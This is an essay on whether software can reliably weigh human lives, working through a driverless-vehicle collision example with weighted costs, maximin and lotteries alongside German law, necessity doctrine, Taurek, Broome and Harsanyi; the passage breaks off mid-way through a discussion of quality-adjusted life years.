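# Can software weigh human lives reliably? Comparability, indeterminate rules and the need for a definite answer

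## What weighing lives in software involves

Some computer programs make choices that change people's chances of staying alive. A driverless car's software picks a path through traffic, and every path puts some people at slightly more risk and others at slightly less. Software that ranks patients for a donated liver moves one patient down the list when it moves another up. These differences usually don't determine whether someone lives or dies, but occasionally they do, and the software then puts one person's life or interests ahead of another's, whether or not its designers thought of their work that way.

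Even rare situations come up when there are enough rides. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### How a program chooses

Most such programs work in the same way. The program lists the options, gives each one a score, and returns the option with the best score. In driving, an option is a trajectory, meaning a planned series of positions over the next few seconds. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a paper on a driving system that learns from data, puts the rule in one line:

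τ* = arg max s(τ, o)

Here o is the sensor data, τ is a candidate trajectory, s is its score, and τ* is the candidate with the highest score. The score may reflect how closely the trajectory matches what human drivers did, how safe it is by some measure, or how well it follows traffic rules.

Some designs score each option as a cost and choose the lowest. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that samples many trajectories and discards those above a maximum acceptable risk, unless all of them exceed it. It then computes a cost for each remaining trajectory, follows the one with the lowest cost, and repeats the process at the next time step. One exception to this pattern is *MeanFuser* (2026), in which a neural network can build a new trajectory from the candidates without explicitly scoring each one.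 But listing and scoring options is common enough to serve as the standard case, and it covers patient rankings too. One liver allocation rule takes each patient's medical urgency, subtracts a penalty for distance from the donor hospital, and sorts patients by the result.

A program of this kind can only return an option on its list, so it cannot return a safer path that was left off. It also always returns something, because any finite list of scores has a highest value, and if two options tie for it, the code takes the first or picks one at random. A definite output is therefore no evidence that the question had a definite answer.

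### A vehicle that cannot stop

Suppose a driverless vehicle cannot stop in time and must take one of two paths. Path A exposes one pedestrian to a 0.20 risk of death. Path B exposes three other people to a 0.08 risk each. Nobody else is in danger on either path. Geoff Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes this general type of case, in which the vehicle must impose a risk on someone and the question is how to divide the risk between people.

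| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 3 |
| Risk of death for each | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Total expected deaths | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Expected deaths are the individual risks added together, and A has fewer. Over a hundred emergencies exactly like this one, a fleet that always took A would kill about 20 people, and a fleet that always took B about 24.

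Path B is better if the aim is to minimise the highest individual risk. On path A only one person is at risk, but that risk is two and a half times what anyone would face on path B. Derek Leben bases a decision procedure on this aim in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they bargained from a fair starting position. Leben's rule for vehicles, maximin, is to find the lowest chance of survival under each action and choose the action where that chance is highest. The lowest chance is 0.80 on path A and 0.92 on path B, so maximin selects B.

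Both considerations have something to be said for them, and they recommend different paths.

### Scales, orderings and weights

Some comparisons need only a simple rule. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate this with a car buyer who cares only about price and speed. A BMW at 50,000 euros with a top speed of 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln at 60,000 euros with a top speed of 130 km/h. Neither the BMW nor a Volkswagen Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h dominates the other. In the vehicle case, A and B would both dominate a third path that put one person at a 0.25 risk, because that path would be worse on both counts. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

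As Emmerich and Deutz point out, if each of two options is better than the other on some criterion, adding more criteria will not change that. An engineer who also considered which pedestrian had broken a traffic rule, for example, would have a fuller description of the case but still no dominant path.

To get further, the program has to trade one consideration against another, and how it can do that depends on the kind of comparison available. An *ordinal* comparison shows which option is better, and a *cardinal* comparison also shows by how much. In the vehicle case, an ordinal comparison shows only that A is better on expected deaths and B is better on highest individual risk. A cardinal comparison adds that A is better by 0.04 expected deaths and B by 0.12 in highest individual risk. A *common scale* is a single measure on which every option gets a number, so that any two can be compared.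 A common scale for this case would have to specify how much a difference of 0.04 in expected deaths is worth relative to a difference of 0.12 in highest individual risk.

A *weight* supplies that exchange rate: it is the number that fixes how much one consideration counts against another in a combined score. Combining several objectives into one number by means of weights is called *scalarisation*. Let w be the weight on total expected deaths, and 1 − w the weight on the highest individual risk. Then:

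- cost of A = 0.20w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20
- cost of B = 0.24w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.08 + 0.16w

The cost of A is 0.20 whatever the weight. The cost of B is 0.16 when w is 0.5, which is lower than A's, and 0.224 when w is 0.9, which is higher. The two costs are equal at w = 0.75, so A has the lower cost only if a unit of expected deaths counts for more than three times as much as a unit of individual risk.

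Once w has a value, the program has a *complete ordering*, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Emmerich and Deutz note that any set of positive weights extends the dominance ranking to a complete ordering. Dominance therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of positive weights to another. Wolfert (2026) concludes in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* that the optimiser applies the trade-offs people wrote into the coefficients rather than discovering them.

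Designers also make value judgments before they set the weights. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes three versions of a planner's risk cost. The "egoistic" version counts only the risk to the vehicle itself, the "altruistic" version counts only the risk to others, and the "collective" version counts both. The vehicle would drive differently under each version even if the weight on risk were the same.

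### May lives be compared, can they be, and is there always an answer?

It is easy to run these questions together.

Whether anyone *may* compare lives is a question of morality and law, so the arithmetic above is irrelevant to it. A *prohibited comparison* is one that morality or law forbids, whether or not it could be made. For example, adding up three risks of 0.08 is easy, but a court could still forbid a manufacturer to act on the sum.

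Whether lives *can* be compared is a question about value. It depends on whether there is a common scale that captures what matters about the options, or only scales that people have imposed on them. Someone could accept that a common scale exists and still think it wrong to use it.

Comparison might yield an answer in most cases but not all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) stresses that when comparison fails, it fails between particular options, not between the values behind them. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may clearly prefer one mixed basket to another. The same is true of the two paths. If path B put each of the three people at a risk of 0.067 instead of 0.08, its total expected deaths would be 0.201, still slightly worse than A, so neither path would dominate. But A would win only if the total had a weight above 0.99. Almost anyone who gives the highest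 individual risk any real importance would choose B, although the two considerations are as different in kind as before.

### What an indeterminate comparison is not

An *indeterminate comparison* is one where the rule establishes neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* call such options "incommensurable". Philosophers disagree about the cause, which might be vague concepts, a fourth relation (besides better, worse and equal), or the absence of any relation. Confusingly, engineers call two options "incomparable" when neither dominates the other, which is a much weaker claim. Three other situations look similar to indeterminate comparisons but call for different remedies.

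Perfect knowledge of the facts would not settle the vehicle case. Nobody knows who will die, but even if the sensors were perfect and the figures 0.20 and 0.08 exactly right, the total would still favour A and the highest individual risk would still favour B. Wang makes the same point with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student could know precisely what each choice would achieve and still find neither better. A minority of philosophers reply that there is always a right answer and that people merely fail to know it. Even if they are right, the missing knowledge is about values, and sensors cannot provide it.

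**Disagreement between people.** If one engineer is sure that w should be 0.5 and another is sure it should be 0.9, they disagree, but each has a definite answer. Indeterminacy can arise even when people agree. Wang imagines experts who are all certain that no single set of precise weights is correct. Suppose they all accept every weight from 0.6 to 0.9 as defensible and none outside it. That is a *weight range*, the set of weights that a value theory leaves open. The tipping point of 0.75 falls inside it, so the experts' agreement doesn't settle the case.

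If A and B were exactly tied, any improvement to A, however slight, would make it the better path. This gives the *small improvement test*: if slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other, the two were not equally good. Suppose the risk on path A falls from 0.20 to 0.199. For a program with w fixed at 0.75, where the costs had been equal, A is now better, so that was a real tie. For the experts, who give a range for w, the comparison is as open as before, because path B still has the lower cost at 0.6 and path A at 0.9. By this test, their case was not a tie. The distinction matters because tossing a coin is a good response to a tie, but much less clearly a good response to an open question about who should bear a risk of death.

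### Four tests of reliability

People dispute the correct answers to questions about weighing lives, so there is no agreed answer key for checking a program that weighs them. Its reliability has to be assessed without knowing the correct answers, and four tests for doing so seem reasonable.

One test of reliability is whether the same case gets the same answer. Fixed code with fixed weights passes almost by default, unlike a coin toss. But if engineers change the weights between software versions, the software can handle the same emergency differently in June than it did in March. Weights based on surveys can also change if respondents' views do.

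*The answer follows from a rule that someone can defend.* Current practice looks weak on this requirement. Wang reports that engineers set the weights of driving planners by trying them on test scenarios, and that nobody claims the results express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. A planner might drive very well and still fail this requirement. Finding a single best option doesn't help, because, as Wolfert argues, the option is best only relative to the input numbers.

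*The answer does not depend on an arbitrary choice of weight.* *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012), a paper on decision models with several goals, concedes that putting different consequences on one scale may require "essentially arbitrary decisions". In the vehicle case, with w at 0.8, path A wins with the lower combined score, 0.200 to 0.208. Replacing total expected deaths with the *average* risk across the four people seems like a technicality, but it reverses the result. Geisslinger and colleagues use the average in their own planner, for the sensible reason that the score should not grow with the number of people. The average risk is still lower on path A, at 0.05 against 0.06, but with the same weight of 0.8 the combined scores become 0.080 for A and 0.064 for B, so path B wins. An engineer who did not notice this would reverse the decision without changing any stated priority,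 though making the weight on the average four times as large would restore the old trade-off. By contrast, the altered case with risks of 0.067 passes this test, because path B wins under either formula at nearly any weight.

*The answer arrives in time.* A vehicle has a fraction of a second to act, while a transplant team has hours. Wang thinks it a real defect that AI systems cannot recognise open comparisons, but accepts that a car which handed every one of them to a human driver would defeat its own purpose and be dangerous. This test therefore conflicts with the demand for a defensible rule. A car whose program stopped to report "no determinate answer" would still hit someone, even though that report might be more honest than picking a path.

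The time limit applies to the vehicle, however, not to the people who programmed it. They chose the weights months or years earlier. Newer systems may have no explicit weights. According to *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers now commonly train the scorer to imitate a separate measure of driving quality. But people still choose that measure before the vehicle meets any emergency. They are also choosing for every similar case, so they do not have the excuse of time pressure that a human driver often has.

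## The view that human lives must not be compared

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former minister of state in the German government, and his co-author Nathalie Weidenfeld make the most direct case for treating the choice between lives as a prohibited comparison. They accept that a program can add up risks. They argue that a state founded on individual rights cannot let it do so when the risks are to people's lives. Their argument has four steps:

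1. The right to life is absolute, in the sense that nobody may set it against other values, such as economic gain, or against other lives.
2. A democratic constitution protects this right against the state and against other people, and no benefit to third parties, however large, makes up for violating it.
3. Every optimisation combines values into a total and trades them off against each other.
4. A program that optimises over lives therefore does what the constitution forbids.

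Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object to comparing lives, whatever the result. In the case of the vehicle that cannot stop, any value of w sets a rate at which lower risks to some people offset a higher risk to another, and they reject all such rates. They would not weigh one life against 17 injuries, or favour one potential victim over another for having more years left to live.

Defenders of this view draw on what John Rawls called the *separateness of persons*. Someone who has a tooth drilled accepts pain now for comfort later, which is reasonable because the same person gets both. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the greatest total welfare, treats a whole society like that one patient, so that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. On path A, the pedestrian who takes on a 0.20 risk gets nothing in return for the lower total, which benefits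 three other people.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also raise two practical problems with software that minimises injuries. Suppose six people walk into the road without looking, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. Minimising injuries could then sacrifice the one person who did nothing wrong. And if cars in unavoidable collisions steered towards the best-protected vehicle, buyers would have a reason to choose less safe cars. These are good objections to counting only injuries, but they don't show that scoring itself is wrong, because an engineer could add fault or incentives to the score.

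The third step seems the weakest, because some optimisation involves no adding. Leben's maximin rule, for example, compares only how the worst-off person would fare under each option. It never treats one person's gain as compensation for another's loss, so Rawls's point about the separateness of persons is not an objection to it. The point is an objection to the sum, which favours path A, but not to comparing one pedestrian's 0.20 with another's 0.08, which favours path B. To rule out maximin too, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have to rely on their first step, that nobody may compare lives at all.

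### What German law forbids

The main legal authority for the view is the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The court held that this violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity as far as it affected passengers and crew, because they could not escape and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others.

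The judges rejected several arguments for weighing the lives on board against those on the ground. One was that the passengers would probably die soon anyway, but the judges held that the constitution protects a life however long it has left. They also doubted that officials on the ground could be sure of the facts in time. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". They accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but said it can only use constitutional means. None of this reasoning depends on how many people are on the ground.

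The judgment rules out a law that authorises the deliberate killing of uninvolved people to save others, but it does not ban all weighing of lives. The judges found that shooting down an unmanned plane, or one with only attackers on board, would not violate basic rights. In the second case, they weighed the severity of killing the attackers against the importance of the lives saved, and found the measure proportionate because the attackers had created the danger and could end it at any time. They still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. The court left open how criminal law should treat someone who nevertheless ordered the shooting down of a plane with uninvolved people on board.

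The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), 14 experts appointed by the German transport minister, considered what this view meant for vehicles. A former constitutional court judge chaired the commission, and Nida-Rümelin addressed it as an outside expert. The commission's rule 7 requires one kind of comparison, in which software must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.

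Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought such choices depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide that the driver was not culpable. The commission did not think programmers could readily turn such verdicts into general instructions written in advance.

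Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't.

Parliament adopted only part of this. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). Section 1e requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-prevention system that meets three conditions:

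- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government said it wanted to give effect to the commission's findings. It judged a general rule more suitable than trying to settle individual dilemmas, which would always leave gaps. Yet section 1e neither bans offsetting victims nor requires saving the greater number.

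The number of people on a path is not a personal characteristic, so a manufacturer could claim to comply with section 1e whether it programmed its vehicles to take path A or path B. The duty to reduce harm perhaps slightly favours A. But the bill states that any rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, so a court could still read a ban on offsetting into the section.

A 2022 decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, added that a vehicle must not prioritise the protection of its occupants over that of people outside it. This rule doesn't help with the running example, where no occupant is in danger.

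### Necessity in English and American law

English and American courts are also reluctant to let people sacrifice some lives to save others, for somewhat different reasons. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) examines the defence of necessity, which covers people who break the criminal law to prevent some other harm. Some courts treat necessity as an *excuse*, meaning that the act was wrong but extreme pressure overcame the person's will. This would not cover a programmer who made the decision calmly, so the programmer would need necessity to be a *justification*, which makes an otherwise criminal act lawful.

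Courts have seldom accepted that saving some lives justifies intentionally killing another person. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a companion who they thought was about to die anyway. An English court convicted them of murder, though the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. But in *Re A* (2001), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. Doctors expected both twins to die within months without the operation, and the stronger twin had a 94% chance of surviving it.

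Santoni de Sio identifies three features that made *Re A* exceptional. The twin who died was, through no fault of her own, preventing the other's survival; she would have died soon in any case; and a court gave permission beforehand, after hearing expert evidence. The running example has none of these features. The pedestrian on path A isn't endangering anyone and would be safe if the vehicle took path B, and no judge has examined the case.

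Courts are cautious partly because different goods are hard to measure against each other, a problem lawyers call incommensurability. Santoni de Sio separates three claims that go under this name. The conceptual claim is that no objective measure exists. Even with property, it is hard to say whether a van Gogh is worth more than a Bible handed down for generations in a religious family. The epistemic claim is that a measure may exist, but people in an emergency lack the time or information to apply it. The moral claim is that each person's rights must be respected, whether or not anyone could measure one life against another.

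Only the moral claim amounts to a prohibition on comparing lives. Better sensors and faster computers might in principle overcome much of the epistemic problem, although Santoni de Sio thinks the long-term effects of a policy would remain hard to assess. Better technology would not affect the conceptual or moral claims.

He mentions a possible exception for catastrophes. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that it would be wrong to torture one person to save two others, but permissible to save a thousand. Such an exception makes the prohibition easier to accept in extreme cases, but if a thousand lives can outweigh a right, someone has to decide how many lives are enough, which is a question about weights. International human rights law avoids this question by banning torture in all circumstances.

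### Taurek's argument that numbers do not count

The philosopher John Taurek reached a related conclusion without relying on rights. In his essay *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), a rescuer has a limited supply of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek thought the numbers alone gave no reason to do so, and said he would toss a coin. As Lawlor (2006) explains in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, if the five get the drug, they are certain to live and David has no chance, while a coin toss gives all six a 50% chance.

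Taurek first argued that if David owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the five. He thought that a friend of David's could give it to him too, and concluded that nobody has a general duty to prevent the larger number of deaths. He also denied that deaths add up the way damaged objects do. Someone who loses five paintings in a fire suffers five losses, but when five people die, each of them loses only one life.

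Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may favour himself because his own life is at stake, but that this gives a stranger no similar permission. Parfit also argued that one harm can be greater than another even if no single person suffers all of it. In his view, saving more people matters more because each person matters equally.

Frances Kamm's reply, developed in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), doesn't require adding lives together. Suppose a rescuer can save either Charlie or both Able and Baker:

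1. It is worse if Able and Baker both die than if only Able dies, because Baker's death is a further loss and nobody gains from it.
2. From an impartial point of view, Able's death alone is as bad as Charlie's death alone.
3. It is therefore worse if Able and Baker both die than if only Charlie dies.

A related argument is that Able and Charlie balance each other, so a coin toss would be fair if only they needed rescue. If the rescuer still tosses a coin when Baker is there too, Baker's presence makes no difference to what the rescuer does.

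Taurek's best response is probably to reject the second step. Able's death is worse for Able and Charlie's is worse for Charlie, and Taurek doubted that there was any further fact about which is worse overall. By the small improvement test from the previous section, if the two deaths were equally bad, saving Able along with his favourite hat would be better than saving Charlie. Many people would find it offensive to choose between them on the basis of a hat. If that reaction is right, the deaths are not exactly equal in the sense that Kamm's argument needs, and she can't simply swap one for the other. But Taurek's position has a serious drawback, because his reasoning still leads to a coin toss when the choice is between one person and ten billion, a case the philosopher Sanders considers.

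Lawlor accepts that a coin toss has some moral value and may be the right response when the two groups are close enough in size, but he thinks numbers sometimes count.

### What the ban implies for the vehicle

The vehicle will take path A or path B even if its software is barred from comparing lives. The software could then follow a fixed default, use a lottery, or choose on some basis other than the sum.

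A simple default is to brake hard and stay in the lane. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues on technical and regulatory grounds that the default in a crash should be braking rather than swerving. The vehicle in the example can't stop in time, but it can still follow this rule by taking whichever path is straight ahead. The rule is quick, gives the same answer every time, and needs no weights. Its weakness is that the result depends on where people happen to be standing. If path B is straight ahead, the rule leads to only about four more deaths per hundred such emergencies than taking path A would. The difference could be much larger if a crowd were straight ahead and one person were to the side.

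Staying in the lane may also breach the duty not to harm. Hölzer recounts a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which the driver of a runaway tram must choose between two tracks with people on both. Foot thought that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. But this driver will break a duty not to harm on either track, so she concluded that the driver may choose the lesser harm. A vehicle about to hit someone on either path seems to be in the same position as the tram driver. It seems quite unlike the state in the aviation case, which would have killed people who posed no threat in order to stop a threat from someone else.

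The use of lotteries has some legal history. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), members of a ship's crew threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that the defence of necessity might have been available if the crew had drawn lots. Santoni de Sio reports that it is unsettled whether this was ever good law.

However, a coin toss would not treat the four pedestrians equally. In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley reconstructs the principle behind Taurek's coin toss as giving each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone can share equally. In the drug case, a fair coin does this. In the vehicle case, let p be the probability of taking path A. The lone pedestrian's risk is then 0.20p, and the risk to each of the other three is 0.08(1 − p). These are equal when p is 2/7, or about 0.29.

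| Policy | Risk to the lone pedestrian | Risk to each of the other three | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always take B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Take A with probability 2/7 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.229 |

The weighted lottery is arguably the fairest of the four policies, at least until the draw. But a programmer can only calculate the 2/7 by comparing the sizes of different people's risks. Someone who objects to all comparison would have to settle for the fair coin, which leaves one person with two and a half times the risk of the others.

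The strict version of the view also has a more general problem. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a 0.9 risk of death, and the other gives a different pedestrian a 0.001 risk. Nobody would want the software to be indifferent between them. A defender of the view can reasonably reply that choosing the second path compares risks without ranking the people who bear them, but this reply also permits comparing 0.20 with 0.08 in the running example. If adding risks together is still forbidden, the only comparison left favours path B. So a ban on all comparison of risks is very hard to accept, and a ban only on adding up lives and ranking people may well still favour one path.

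### Reducing everyone's risk in advance

The remaining possibility is that the ban allows programmers to reduce total risk, which would favour path A. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving notes in its commentary that nobody knows who the victims will be when programmers write the software. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it was also in the eventual victims' interests before anyone could identify them. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

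*Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Taurek, describes a ship's captain who makes a similar argument. The captain heads for the more populated end of an island and argues that everyone would have wanted this if asked before they knew where they would be.

Whether the argument works for the vehicle depends on how interchangeable people are. A person who is the lone pedestrian in a fraction q of such emergencies, and one of the group of three in the rest, faces a risk of 0.20q if vehicles always take A and 0.08(1 − q) if they always take B. Always taking A is safer for that person only if q is below 2/7, the same figure as before.

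One in four people endangered in these emergencies is the lone pedestrian, so the average value of q is 0.25. Someone with this value has a risk of 0.05 under A and 0.06 under B, and should prefer A. But someone who is alone in 30% of these emergencies has a risk of 0.060 under A and 0.056 under B, so being alone slightly more often than average is enough to reverse the result. The commission's condition is therefore much easier to meet for better brakes, which make everyone safer, than for a policy on whom to hit when the brakes aren't enough.

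The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule written in advance, and parliament did not know who would be on the hijacked plane. The court still struck it down, and refused to infer that passengers had agreed to it. So the victims being unknown can't be the whole difference between reducing risk and trading off lives.

Two other differences seem more important. The passengers faced almost certain death, while the pedestrian on path A would probably survive. The state would also have killed the passengers as a means of stopping the attack, whereas hitting the pedestrian does nothing to protect the other three, who would be just as safe if the vehicle took path A and it were empty. These differences make a policy of reducing total risk easier to defend than shooting down the plane, but they don't make it fair to people who are often alone.

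The commission refused to infer from the vaccination argument that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. But it thought it reasonable to minimise deaths when several people are already in immediate danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. Its members could not agree on such cases, which may well include the running example, and recommended further study.

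### Accepting dilemmas and limiting automation

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would not be troubled that their view fails to select a path. They think some situations are true moral dilemmas, in which a person incurs guilt whatever they do, and that a humane legal order requires accepting this. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a formula that makes one of the two paths innocent. The commission takes a similar approach to manufacturers. A death caused by a vehicle remains a wrong, as does one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to prevent the death.

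They propose limiting automation. They argue that assistance systems can provide all the safety benefits of digital technology while a human driver remains responsible. They also expect inner cities to keep a mixture of automated and ordinary traffic for decades, with children running into the road and drivers negotiating at junctions. Hölzer gives some support to the case for assistance systems, citing road-safety researchers who concluded that a driver working together with the vehicle's technology could, under certain conditions, be as safe as a fully automated car, or safer.

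The claim about safety is empirical and could be false. If fully driverless vehicles prevent more deaths than assistance systems do, more people will die if they are limited. It would be awkward for opponents of full automation to reply that these lives must not be counted. The commission itself says that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and checking this means adding up harm to different people.

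Limiting automation would not remove the dilemma from software entirely, because an assistance system that brakes or steers in an emergency can also affect who is hit. When a human driver makes the final choice, it is usually a reflex, which follows no rule that anyone could defend in advance. But the driver can answer for the choice afterwards, and a court can judge the driver in light of the circumstances. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld consider this accountability worth preserving, though it does not change which pedestrian is at risk.

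## The view that lives can be placed on a common scale

People who reject the ban usually start by pointing out that governments and health services have limited budgets, so every choice about safety or treatment already favours some lives over others. They argue that refusing to compare lives can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a government spends $10 million on road barriers that prevent one death, when safer junctions would prevent a death for every $2 million. Moving the money would prevent five deaths instead of one. An official who won't compare the two groups of road users can't explain what is wrong with the original budget.

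This shows only that lives are comparable in easy cases. The full version of the view also holds that the options have a complete ordering, and that a common scale could represent it.

### What the scale would measure

The philosopher John Broome gives the most systematic account of this view in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He pictures each option as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each time. Each cell contains that person's wellbeing at that time. To compare two options, he reduces each grid to a single value. He argues for evaluating each row first, to find how good that person's whole life is, and then combining the values of the lives. When the same people exist under both options, he defends adding these values.

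On this account, a death is bad because of the wellbeing it removes from someone's life. Counting deaths is therefore only a rough substitute for measuring lost wellbeing, since a death at 20 usually removes more than a death at 90. Broome grants that "better than" has vague borders, but he treats this as a blurring of the ordering rather than a gap in it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population with three premises:

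1. The ranking of options by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.
2. For each person, the ranking of options by how good they are for that person obeys it too.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

None of these premises mentions adding. Yet together they imply that a sum can represent the overall value of an option:

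EU(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is the utility of that outcome for person i. "Utility" is a technical term for a number derived from how lotteries rank. If an outcome is exactly as good for someone as a lottery with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, its utility is halfway between theirs.

Harsanyi took the axioms behind the first premise from the economist Jacob Marschak, whose first postulate is that preference gives a complete ordering of all prospects. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that every comparison has an answer, and shows what form the answers must take.

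The same premise excludes any concern for the highest individual risk. In the case of the vehicle that cannot stop, the formula gives paths A and B the same score of 0.20 when w is 0.75. But the weighted lottery that gives all four pedestrians the same risk scores 0.186, which is better because lower scores are better. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it makes a lottery between two equally good options as good as either. Someone who thinks that sharing the risk makes the choice fairer has to reject the premise. The economist Peter Diamond rejected it for much the same reason in 1967, and his objection still seems a good one.

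### Why the sum needs comparisons between people

Accepting all three premises doesn't yet give a common scale. A person's ranking of lotteries fixes their utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The ranking doesn't show how large that person's unit is compared with someone else's. As Greaves explains, the theorem therefore supports at most a *weighted* sum of people's wellbeing, and it doesn't determine the weights.

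The gap can affect which path the vehicle should take. Let death be 0 and survival 1 on each pedestrian's own scale. If each of the three people on path B has a weight of 1 and the lone pedestrian has a weight of *a*, the expected loss is 0.20*a* on path A and 0.24 on path B, so A is better only if *a* is below 1.2. An engineer who believed that the lone pedestrian had 25% more to lose could accept every premise and still choose B.

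The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate worry that utilities derived from lotteries might not measure wellbeing at all. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one, so Harsanyi did not confuse one definite quantity with another. She accepts the point about weights.

In 1932, Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could supply the missing weights scientifically, because each person has direct access to only one mind. Economists had argued for progressive taxation on the grounds that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so taking from the rich and giving to the poor raises total utility. As *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts, Robbins pointed out that this argument compares the satisfactions of different people and therefore involves an ethical judgment.

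Harsanyi's dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) argues that people compare the utilities of others all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If Rᵢ lists all the characteristics of person i that affect their tastes, and Aᵢ describes their situation, then a single function V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ) gives the utility of anyone in any situation, and this makes the comparisons true or false. Nobody knows V well, and estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make the comparisons meaningless.

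His 1955 article adds the rule that if two people show no observable difference, it is unwarranted to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same things. He admits that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much pleasure admirers of a very esoteric art form really get from it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that comparisons are meaningless, but it may not fully answer Robbins, because a psychological law connecting characteristics to utility already presupposes a unit that applies to everyone. Under the rule of evidence, the vehicle should give pedestrians equal weight, because its sensors detect almost nothing about what each has to lose. But those weights are unmeasured and reflect either ignorance or a moral commitment to equality.

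Robbins's doubt doesn't support path B either. Harsanyi notes that adding requires comparing *differences* in utility between people, while maximin requires comparing their *levels* of utility to identify who is worst off. Leben's rule avoids this problem by treating chances of survival as if they were equally valuable to everyone.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists can't measure V, so they use cruder scales. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number for health-related quality of life, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The quality numbers usually come from surveys.

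Herlitz (2022), in *Cost-Effectiveness, Incompleteness, and Discrimination*, compares two outcomes for 1,000 people. In one they live for 20 years in perfect health, and in the other for 28 years in imperfect health:

- 1,000 × 20 × 1.0 = 20,000 QALYs
- 1,000 × 28 × 0.7 = 19,600 QALYs

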